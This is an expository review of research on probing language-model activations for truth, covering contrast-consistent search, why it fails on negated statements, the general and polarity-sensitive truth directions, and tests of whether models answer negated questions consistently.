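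The CCS loss doesn't measure whether the probe's answers are correct. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every question leaves the loss unchanged, so it also can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can never score below 50%.

Across ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for a model called UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to recover correct answers even when the model gave wrong ones, but they noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the long prompt may have confused the model more than it misled it. They did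 not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

### Contrast-consistent search on plain negations

In most of Burns and colleagues' contrast pairs, the texts ended in opposite answers, such as "Yes" and "No" or "Positive" and "Negative". Levinstein and Herrmann instead paired each of their plain statements about science and companies with its negation. The CCS probes they trained on LLaMA 30b reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, on a measure where the lowest possible score is 50%.

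The average readings reveal what some of these probes had found. The figures below are for probes with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average reading, affirmative | Average reading, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half of the affirmative sentences were true, and so were about half of the negated ones, so a probe that detected truth would have averaged around 0.5 on both. At layer 60, the probe gave almost every affirmative sentence a reading near 1 and almost every negated one a reading near 0, because it had learned to detect "not". A probe that gave exactly 0.968 to every affirmative sentence and 0.035 to every negated one would have a loss of about 0.001 while getting half the pairs wrong. Its readings for a statement and its negation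 would sum to almost exactly one, whether or not the statement was true.

Normalisation was supposed to rule this out, and it does for a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activation. Once both groups of activations have the same average, their weighted sums do too, so no cutoff can put all the affirmative sentences on one side and all the negated ones on the other. A probe with a hidden layer can exploit subtler differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann's preprint didn't distinguish between the two kinds of probe. They added the distinction in the version published in 2024 and thanked the researcher Daniel Filan for it.

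The correction narrows the finding about "not", but CCS still fails. According to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version that the two philosophers posted online, linear probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004 with accuracies of only 53% to 56%. The probes had found directions in the activations that met the consistency requirement but tracked neither negation nor truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a possible explanation, which is that normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the texts in a pair, and CCS then tends to pick up the next most prominent, which need not be the difference between true and false.

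### Why coherence cannot single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no cleverer normalisation would solve the underlying problem. Take any sentence *x* and any property *P* that it might have, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not-*x* or not-*P*) = 1

This follows from the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one. The claim here is "*x* is true and commonly believed", and its negation is "*x* is false or not commonly believed". Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

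| | Commonly believed | Not commonly believed |
|---|---|---|
| *x* is true | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| *x* is false | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The probability that *x* is true and commonly believed is 0.6, so the probability that it is not both is 0.4. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would be consistent if it gave *x* a reading of 0.6 and its negation a reading of 0.4. A probe that tracked truth, with readings of 0.7 and 0.3, would also be consistent, as would one that tracked "true or commonly believed", with readings of 0.9 and 0.1. Requiring the two readings to sum to one therefore can't distinguish between these probes.

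The example is less natural than it looks, because the reading of 0.4 is not the probability that not-*x* is true and commonly believed. If *x* is an obscure truth, neither *x* nor not-*x* is both true and commonly believed, so a probe that detects that one property in every sentence would give both a low reading and fail the test. To pass, the probe has to detect one property in affirmative sentences and another in negated ones. This is possible, since the LLaMA 30b probes with a hidden layer could evidently distinguish the two kinds of sentence, but it seems an odd thing for a probe to learn. "Believed by Alice" is a better example, because if Alice's opinions are consistent, a probe can detect this property in every sentence and always pass.

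In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about CCS. It applies to any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal. A probe can output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. "Are cats mammals?" then gets 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", while "Is Paris in Spain?" gets 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". Every pair of outputs sums to one and contains a zero, so both parts of the loss are zero. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort 1,000 questions into two groups, and a probe for any of them would have zero loss. A second theorem extends the result to probes whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1.

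Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that such probes exist. Most of them may not be expressible as linear probes, and training may never find them. The probe that training does find depends on what is prominent in the activations, so they tested what happens when something other than the right answer is prominent.

CCS did well when Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was given film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. When either "Banana" or "Shed" was added to each prompt at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead detected which word the prompt contained, with 100% accuracy.

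Real data rarely contains anything so artificial, so another version added the opinion of a character called Alice to each prompt, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. However, the prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which encourages the model to agree with her, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. A third experiment is harder to dismiss. In the worked examples, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt did not include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics.

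Farquhar and colleagues doubt that requiring consistency over "and" and "or" as well as "not" would exclude such features, because a model's representation of what Alice believes would be about as consistent as Alice is. Burns argued in 2022 that a model probably contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people think helps a model predict text from the internet. Roger (2023) provides some evidence for their view in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which reports many linear probes, at right angles to one another, that all have low loss and high accuracy.

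Consistency may also not have contributed much to the success of CCS. Burns and colleagues found that a simpler method, which looks for the direction along which the pairs differ most, averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed the consistency loss and the confidence loss in turn. On statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with both losses and 98% without the consistency loss, but only 70% without the confidence loss. Blocking the useless answer of 0.5 by other means did not restore the lost accuracy. They concluded that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in a well-made set of contrast pairs the truth is often one of those directions. CCS was unreliable when the pairs differed in several ways at once, with accuracy ranging from about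 54% on some sets of questions to 99% or 100% on others.

### What the model might still represent

These results are strong evidence that neither the labelled probes on LLaMA 30b nor the CCS probes detected truth in general. The experiments don't settle whether LLaMA 30b itself represented the truth of negated sentences.

A CCS probe can miss truth that a model's activations contain. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, probes trained with labels worked well on the same prompts where CCS had tracked the words "Banana" and "Shed". The right answer was in the activations, but something else was more prominent. For LLaMA 30b, the obvious test would be to train labelled probes at every layer, on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, and try them on new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann's closest attempt used few negated sentences and covered only three late layers.

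Results on other models suggest that the failure is not universal. In Bao and colleagues' tests, probes trained on affirmative statements worked better on negated ones when the model was more capable. They beat chance on four of the six topics with Llama-3.1-8B and on five with Llama-3.1-70B, both of which are newer than LLaMA 30b. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two models in which probes separated every true negated statement about geography from every false one. One model made little use of this information in its answers, and the other's answers ranked the statements in reverse. Their answers alone would have suggested that neither model understood negation.

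Levinstein and Herrmann take their results as a reason to build better probes, and do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. But they also doubt that an accurate probe would be enough to show what a model believes. They compare such a probe to someone who forecasts whether share prices will rise or fall by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are always right and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares.

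## How models encode truth and negation

When a probe misclassifies negated sentences, the model may not encode whether they are true, or it may encode this in a way the probe misses. Researchers can investigate by comparing how the model's activations separate true sentences from false ones with and without "not".

### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023) made this comparison in *The Geometry of Truth*, partly in response to Levinstein and Herrmann. They studied three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and wrote short sentences that were clearly true or false, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". In the two larger models, true and false sentences formed clearly separate groups within each set. But at layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false affirmative sentences about cities was roughly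 perpendicular to the one that separated true from false negations of those sentences.

They suggested that the activations might record both whether a sentence is true and whether the things it mentions are closely associated, as Beijing and China are. In affirmative sentences about cities, the true ones mention closely associated pairs. Negation reverses this, so "Beijing is not in China" is false but mentions a closely associated pair. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could learn either truth or association, since both predict the labels. If it is also trained on the negated sentences, association no longer predicts the labels.

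Adding the negated city sentences to the training data improved the probes, mainly on negated sentences about Spanish vocabulary. Adding sentences of the form "x is smaller than y" to those of the form "x is larger than y" also helped. Neither form contains "not", so exposure to that word isn't the only source of the benefit. The probes seem to benefit from training on sentences in which truth and some competing feature vary in opposite directions.

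One such feature is how likely the text is. LLaMA-2-70B gives true affirmative sentences about cities a higher probability than false ones, and the correlation between truth and log probability is 0.85. The correlation is −0.63 for the negated versions and −0.89 for negated sentences about Spanish words. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text, and on some sets of negated sentences these probes did worse than chance at separating true from false.

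Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the directions the probes find. They shifted the activations of false sentences about Spanish words along a probe's direction and checked whether the model then labelled them "TRUE". An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labelled false sentences "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from a probe trained on affirmative city sentences had an effect of 0.77, and adding their negations to the training data raised it to 0.85. But adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" sentences cut the effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this drop surprising and did not explain it.

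### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a more exact account of the mismatch between affirmative and negated sentences. In models from the Gemma and LLaMA families, they found that true and false sentences separate within a plane, which takes two directions to describe. The activation at the end of a sentence is approximately

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

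Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, and *p* is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

For affirmative sentences, *p* is +1, so the formula becomes μ + τ·(t_G + t_P), and true and false sentences separate along t_G + t_P. For negated sentences, *p* is −1, so true and false ones separate along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will learn something close to t_G + t_P.

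Suppose that t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5). The affirmative direction is then (1, 1.5) and the negated one (1, −1.5). To score a sentence, the probe multiplies the activation, less μ, by the affirmative direction and adds up the results:

| Sentence | τ | p | τ·p | Activation less μ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 |
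| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 |

The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. The cosine between the two directions is −1.25/3.25, or about −0.38, where 1 means the directions coincide, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite.

If t_G and t_P are at right angles, a probe trained on affirmative sentences reverses the true and false labels of negated sentences when t_P is longer than t_G, performs at chance when they are equally long, and labels the sentences correctly when t_P is shorter. The gap between true and false is also smaller for negated sentences (2.5 in the example, against 6.5 for affirmative ones), so random variation between sentences will make the reversal incomplete. That would produce accuracies somewhat below 50%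 but well above 0%, like those of most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes.

The formula also explains why it helps to train a probe on both affirmative and negated sentences. The simplest probe takes the average activation of the true sentences and subtracts the average for the false ones. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, the contributions of t_P cancel and leave only t_G. If 3% of the sentences are negated, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's easier test, the result is t_G + 0.94·t_P, which is almost the affirmative direction. In the numerical example, about 28% of the training sentences would have to be negated before such a probe stopped classifying negated sentences backwards. Other kinds of probe, including the one Levinstein and Herrmann used, could work with fewer.

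Vicidomini (2026) tested the account in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. He wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative and negated, true and false) and scored each direction only on facts not used to find it. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked false negated sentences above true ones about 92% of the time. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated sentences. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, close to the ratio in the made-up example above.

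Vicidomini then took pairs of sentences that differed in one content word, some affirmative and some negated, and looked for the direction along which the two sentences in a pair differed most. The procedure used no information about which sentences were negated. The direction it found was almost identical to t_P (a cosine of 0.959) and had little similarity to t_G (0.157). In this model, then, the most prominent difference between true and false sentences changes sign under negation.

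Pairing each statement with its own negation should avoid this problem, since τ·p is the same for both, so t_P cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. This fits the near-perfect accuracy of contrast-consistent search on sentences about cities, but not its poor results on LLaMA 30b, where something the formula leaves out must have dominated.

### What the polarity-sensitive direction tracks

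In the table, τ·p is the truth value each sentence would have without the word "not", so it is +1 for both sentences about Paris and France and −1 for both about Paris and Spain. A probe that reads t_P could therefore be tracking a stable and accurate view of the world while ignoring the negation. This inference from the algebra needs support from experiments.

In *Represented but misread*, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements ranked false negated statements about geography above true ones in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus (before any training to act as assistants). The researchers concluded that the probe's direction encoded whether the city and country belong together. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly. The gap between its readings for true and false statements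 rose from −1.28 to +0.69 standard deviations in OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to +3.05 in Apertus. If the readings follow a bell curve, AUROC rose from about 0.18 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from about 0.16 to 0.98 in Apertus.

It is harder to say whether "belong together" amounts to a view about geography. The model might represent that Paris is in France, or only that the two names often occur together. False sentences that link strongly associated names would help to decide. For example, many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the two names often appear together. The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" should get a low reading if the direction tracks facts and a high one if it tracks association.

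On either interpretation, a score far below chance indicates that the direction carries information about truth. Vicidomini's affirmative direction has an AUROC of 0.079 on negated sentences, so reversing its scores would give 0.921.

A probe that reads τ·p can make a model appear to contradict itself. It will give "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the same high reading, perhaps 0.9 each. If each reading were the model's credence in the sentence, the model would be badly inconsistent, because the two would sum to 1.8 rather than 1. But the reading for the negated sentence is about the claim that the earth orbits the sun, so the two readings agree, and the apparent contradiction arises because the researcher assigns the second reading to the wrong sentence.

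To get from τ·p to the truth of the sentence, the model must account for whether the sentence is negated, and models clearly register negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, took sentence pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight", and averaged the differences between their activations to find a negation direction. They then added this direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model translated other sentences. Across six models translating from English, adding it put a negation into 87% to 99% of the translations, and subtracting it removed the negation from 77% to 95%. Random directions typically had no effect. A direction found from English sentences also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese ones, although less reliably in some models.

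So a model may represent both the underlying fact (τ·p) and whether the sentence is negated (*p*), but it may not combine them into the truth of the sentence (τ). Multiplying them gives τ, because *p* × *p* is always 1. A linear probe can't multiply them, since it only takes a weighted sum. If a single linear direction ranks true sentences above false ones, whether affirmative or negated, on topics the probe wasn't trained on, then the model has probably combined them itself.

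A probe trained only on negated sentences gives much weaker evidence that a model represents the effect of negation. The probe can classify every sentence correctly by detecting whether the statement without "not" is true and reversing the answer. The perfect separation of negated statements in *Represented but misread* therefore may not show that the base models had computed how "not" changes a sentence's truth value, even though they encoded the information needed to classify the sentences.

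### How the encoding changes from layer to layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By layer 8, probes trained on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on other affirmative sentences. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences. By the middle layers, the probes worked well on both.

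Poulis and colleagues also estimated how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction accounts for. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 and t_G for about 0.09. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling. Because Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, Poulis and colleagues regard the plane Bürger and colleagues found as a snapshot of an intermediate stage of the model's processing. The shares also fit the rule about lengths, under which an affirmative-trained probe stops reversing its verdicts once t_G is as long as t_P.

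Their description of the early probes as mainly capturing a sentence's polarity can't be quite right, because a probe that detected only whether a sentence contains "not" would treat all affirmative sentences alike and have an AUROC of 0.5 on them. An AUROC near 1 on affirmative sentences and near 0 on negated ones requires information about which cities are in which countries. In the early layers, "not" doesn't seem to affect that information.

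Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B in 2023. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false sentences about cities was opposite for affirmative and negated sentences. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up. Marks and Tegmark thought the model might first compute something like association and only later a more abstract feature closer to truth.

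Zhou and colleagues found that attention in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B carries information about "not" to the phrase it negates. Attention around layer 14 had a large effect on whether the model handled the negation correctly, while the later layers contributed little. They studied how the model completes phrases, and Poulis and colleagues studied how it represents whole statements, so the layers may not correspond exactly. Still, both results indicate that the model combines fact and negation somewhere in its middle layers.

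*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to offer one explanation of why a model trained to predict text would compute truth, even though association already predicts many next words. In the paper's artificial data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. A model that separates true from false can then predict the rest of a text better, and the toy model learned to do so. Extending this explanation to negation goes beyond the experiment, but a negated falsehood such as "Paris is not in Spain" belongs with the true statements. Association alone would be misleading in text of this kind, so a model would predict it better by combining the fact with the negation.

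### Larger and more capable models

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements. These probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice among four kinds of probe made little difference, which supports their view that the model matters more than the probe.

However, their measure of success was an AUROC above 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.05 counted as failure, even though it would mean that the activations contained nearly all the information needed to judge the sentences.

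The choice of layer matters too. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong, which may be why the probes worked on only four of the six topics. A probe a few layers later would probably have done better, at least on sentences about cities. Llama-2-7B is different because at its chosen layer true and false sentences were clearly separate only for Spanish vocabulary, so on most topics a probe had little to carry over. The trend across models is probably real, but it may arise partly because more capable models combine the fact and the negation at an earlier relative depth.

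Newer results mostly support the trend:

- *Social Priors* applied Bürger and colleagues' method to Qwen3-32B, using sentences about cities and Spanish vocabulary along with their negations. The resulting direction carried over to claims of a different kind, about why people use AI. Each retrained copy of the model represented the claims it had learned as more true than competing ones, and this effect was robust to negation.
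- *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered statements in various ways to see when truth probes break down. Negation had no effect on the AUROC of linear or non-linear probes. The models included Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B.

Size alone doesn't determine how well a model reasons with negation. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) gave seven open models of similar size three controlled tests of this ability. Three scored above 85% on every test, while the other four scored below 60% on the test that used statements about unrelated events.

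There is also evidence against treating t_G as the model's record of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found that the direction from Bürger and colleagues' method influenced model outputs almost as strongly as the best direction tested, but generalised poorly to other data. The paper concluded that the direction picks up a real but noisy signal that only partly reflects truth.

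In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader raised a related worry that the general direction might be a mixture of simpler features that happen to track truth in the training sentences, and so could fail on other kinds of text, such as French. The reply was that nobody can rule this out without testing every kind of text, although the direction had carried over to new topics, new types of statement and realistic situations. A direction that passes the negation test may therefore still fail elsewhere. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report a similar result in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Probes on large models were very accurate, and shifting activations along their directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, but coherence was only moderate.

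### Negation in context

These sentences all stood alone, but in real text an earlier sentence may support a claim, contradict it or deny something that would have supported it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how probes respond to such contexts, using versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one example, the text describes a picture with the sentence "Four children are playing in some water" and calls the description correct or incorrect. The claim to be judged is that the children are wet.

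When the text states that the description is incorrect, a model can reasonably respond in two ways. It can accept that statement, which removes the support for the claim that the children are wet. Or it can rely on its own assessment of the description, regardless of whether the text affirms or denies it.

Suppose a probe's reading for "The children are wet" is 0.5 without context and 0.8 after the description is affirmed. If the reading follows the text, it should stay at 0.5 or fall when the description is denied. If it reflects the model's own judgment instead, it should be 0.8 again. A reading of 0.65 is off by 0.15 on both standards, which is half the effect of the affirmed description. Schouten and colleagues scored the probes on each standard this way. No probe can score perfectly on both, so a low score on one doesn't by itself show that the model is inconsistent.

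The readings generally responded to context, but they also often changed in response to unrelated sentences and even strings of random characters, which should have made no difference. The kinds of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. When Schouten and colleagues shifted a model's representation of the earlier sentence along a probe's direction, the reading for the later claim changed too. This suggests that the direction plays some part in how the model draws inferences, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show.

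However, their method hides one kind of inconsistency. They averaged the probe's reading for each claim with one minus its reading for the denial, so the final readings for a claim and its denial always sum to one.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context generally moves true and false sentences further apart. It also suggests that relevant and irrelevant context differ mainly in how they turn the truth direction in larger models, but mainly in how far apart they move true and false sentences in smaller ones.

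When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, they found truth directions that had little in common with those for the bare statements. For simple affirmative and negated sentences about cities, probes trained on the bare statements still worked at most layers but did badly at a few. So when a probe fails on negated sentences in a conversation, the cause may be the surrounding text rather than the negation.

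### When a failed probe is evidence about the model

When a probe trained only on affirmative sentences fails on negated ones, the failure is weak evidence that the model can't represent whether negated sentences are true. Bürger and colleagues' formula predicts this failure even when a model has a general direction that separates true from false sentences of both kinds. The failure does show something about how the model arranges the information at the probed layer. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, fine-tuning the model was enough to correct a wrong ranking, so the arrangement is a property of the model and not just a result of how researchers train probes.

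Probes trained on a balanced mix of sentences would give better evidence of a gap in the model. If their AUROC stayed near 0.5 on negated sentences at every layer while they did well on affirmative ones, the simplest explanation would be that the model never combines the fact with the negation. Non-linear probes would be worth trying too, but their success would be weaker evidence that the model combines the two, because such a probe could do so itself.

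Poulis and colleagues found a possible example of such a gap when they tested counting instead of negation. They used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Even probes trained on exactly this kind of sentence reached an AUROC of only about 0.75, although the model could correctly locate the individual cities. For simple negated sentences, probes on the same model's activations are nearly perfect, and by the middle layers even a probe trained without negated sentences can classify them as true or false.

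LLaMA 30b is older than any of the models in these experiments. But in LLaMA-2-13B, released only a few months later and less than half the size, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements line up in the later layers. So it is quite likely that LLaMA 30b also represented the truth of simple negated sentences, and that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed to detect it.

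## How models' answers change when a question is negated

A model can answer a negated question wrongly even if its middle layers represent the truth of the negated sentence. Researchers test answers in three ways, each for a different version of negation consistency.

In a completion test, the model answers an open question and its negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" If it answers "Madrid" both times, and each answer counts as an assertion, it has asserted both that Madrid is the capital and that it isn't, which would violate the rule against contradictory beliefs.

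In a judgment test, the model answers yes or no to a statement in one conversation and to its negation in another. Answering yes to both violates the rule against contradictory beliefs, and answering no to both violates the rule that disbelieving a statement means believing its negation.

A probability test asks how likely the statement and its negation are, and checks whether the two credences sum to one.

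The oldest tests use sentence completion. Kassner and Schütze reported in 2020 that language models of the time gave much the same completions for "Birds can" and "Birds cannot".

### Repeating the original answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, ran a completion test on eight more recent models. They took questions from six benchmarks. Two cover general facts, two require reasoning about invented people and places, and two are about images. They negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and discarded 17% of the resulting pairs, mostly because "never" had changed the meaning. They kept about half of the remaining 105,048 pairs for the final test.

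Giving the same answer to the negated question counted as a failure only if the model had answered the original question correctly.

| Model | Answer changed | Answer repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9% | 47.1% |
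| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B-IT | 62.6% | 37.4% |

When the models changed their answers, the new answer was of the right kind, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. But it didn't have to be correct. If a question had several right answers, a model could pass by switching from one to another.

The models also repeated an answer to the negated question more often when they had been more confident in it. We would expect the opposite if a model used its knowledge of the answer to rule it out, since the more certain someone is that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the more easily they should avoid naming it when asked for a city that is not the capital. The link between confidence and repetition is an average over the six open models, and its strength and shape varied between them.

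Whether the models could reason before answering matters a great deal for interpreting these results. The open models always chose the most likely next token, and the analysis of their internal workings concerns the answer they form as soon as the question ends. Yoon and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason first, so the figures for those two may describe quick answers. They don't show how often the models would fail after working through the question.

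### How a model finds another answer

Yoon and colleagues then studied how four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, process negation internally when they handle it correctly. They swapped parts of the model's activations between a question and its negated version and measured how much the answer changed. Information about "not" first reached the words that name the kind of answer wanted, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. It then moved from those words to the last token of the prompt in layers 22 to 25, with very little going directly from "not" to the last token.

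Negating a question shifted the activation at the last token in a similar direction, whatever the question was about. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift therefore seems to encode the negation, and the later layers produce a replacement answer.

Three changes in those layers produce it. Some attention heads (the units that make up the attention mechanism) normally attend to "Spain" and retrieve "Madrid", but do this less under negation. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Finally, certain neurons promote particular cities, such as Paris.

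These neurons tend to favour similar candidates whatever the original answer was. If a model usually answers negated questions about capitals with "Paris", it will be right when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" but wrong when asked "What is not the capital of France?" Consistent with this, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answers less often when the original answer was also their most common answer to negated questions of that kind.

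Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human negation in which people use the original answer to work out what to exclude. The contrast may be too sharp, because a model that retrieves "Madrid" less strongly when the question mentions Spain already treats Madrid differently from other cities. The model seems to lack a step that checks the replacement against the answer it is supposed to avoid.

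In the failures, the same changes occurred but were weaker. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its answer. Artificially strengthening the changes in cases where the model had always repeated its answer reduced the repetition rate to 58%. These results explain how a failure happens better than they explain the effect of confidence. Yoon and colleagues found no evidence in any of the four models that the relevant heads supported the original answer more strongly in the failures.

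Zhou and colleagues describe a similar combination of processes in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models partly suppress whatever the negated phrase suggests, but rely more on building a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. Zhou and colleagues attribute failures mainly to later attention that overrides these processes, while Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is often too weak. On both accounts, the models process "not" even when they fail, but other processing outweighs it.

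Training can make a model pass the test without giving it the missing step. When Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on examples of acceptable alternatives, it changed 97% of its answers to negated questions about general facts, up from 58%. But after training, an average of about 92% of its answers within a category were identical. When the answer to avoid was its most common one, it changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before training. A different method, which required a larger shift when the model had been more confident, also reached 97% and kept the answers varied. The model trained this way changed 85% of its answers on the five benchmarks it hadn't trained on, up from 47%.

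### Misreading or contradiction?

If a model answers "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", it would be odd to conclude that it believes Madrid is not the capital of Spain. The question is strange because almost any answer would be correct. A person who received it in a message might well assume that the "not" was a typing error and reply "Madrid" to be helpful. Some of Yoon and colleagues' other questions are stranger still, such as "What is never the capital of India?" They had a model screen the questions for grammar and meaning, and told it not to reject a question for being unusual in conversation.

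If models misread or silently repair such questions, a warning might help. Barreto and Jana's *This is not a Disimprovement* (2025) tested prompts that warned models about negation or assigned them a suitable persona. The prompts raised overall accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points over the strongest baselines, but by up to 25% on negated questions with distractors. When changing the prompt is enough to correct an answer, the model already had the ability to answer correctly.

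Repair doesn't fit all the evidence, though. If a model treated "not" as a mistake, it shouldn't repeat "Paris" more readily than "Madrid" just because Paris is its usual answer to negated questions. The influence of favourite answers looks more like competition between possible answers, as does the partial suppression of the original answer when the model fails. I would expect a model that ignored "not" altogether to show no suppression.

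That makes many of the repetitions look like failed attempts at negation, which don't show that the model has contradictory beliefs. To show that, a researcher would have to find that the model accepts the statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", and a completion test doesn't measure this.

### Judging a statement and its negation

Judgment tests do ask about it, but the wording needs care. "Is it not correct that Madrid is the capital?" sounds like an invitation to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*

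(2026) points out that adding "not" to a question in this way can encourage a model to say yes, whatever it would otherwise have answered. The safer form is "Is it true that Madrid is not the capital?"

Li, He and Li (2026) used that form in *Beyond Calibration*. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For example, a short text might support a claim, contradict it or leave it open. For each label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and, in a separate request, "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its reasoning switched off.

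Qwen leaned towards "no" on both a question and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, and towards "yes" on both in only about four. It therefore almost never accepted a contradiction, but it often rejected a statement without accepting its negation.

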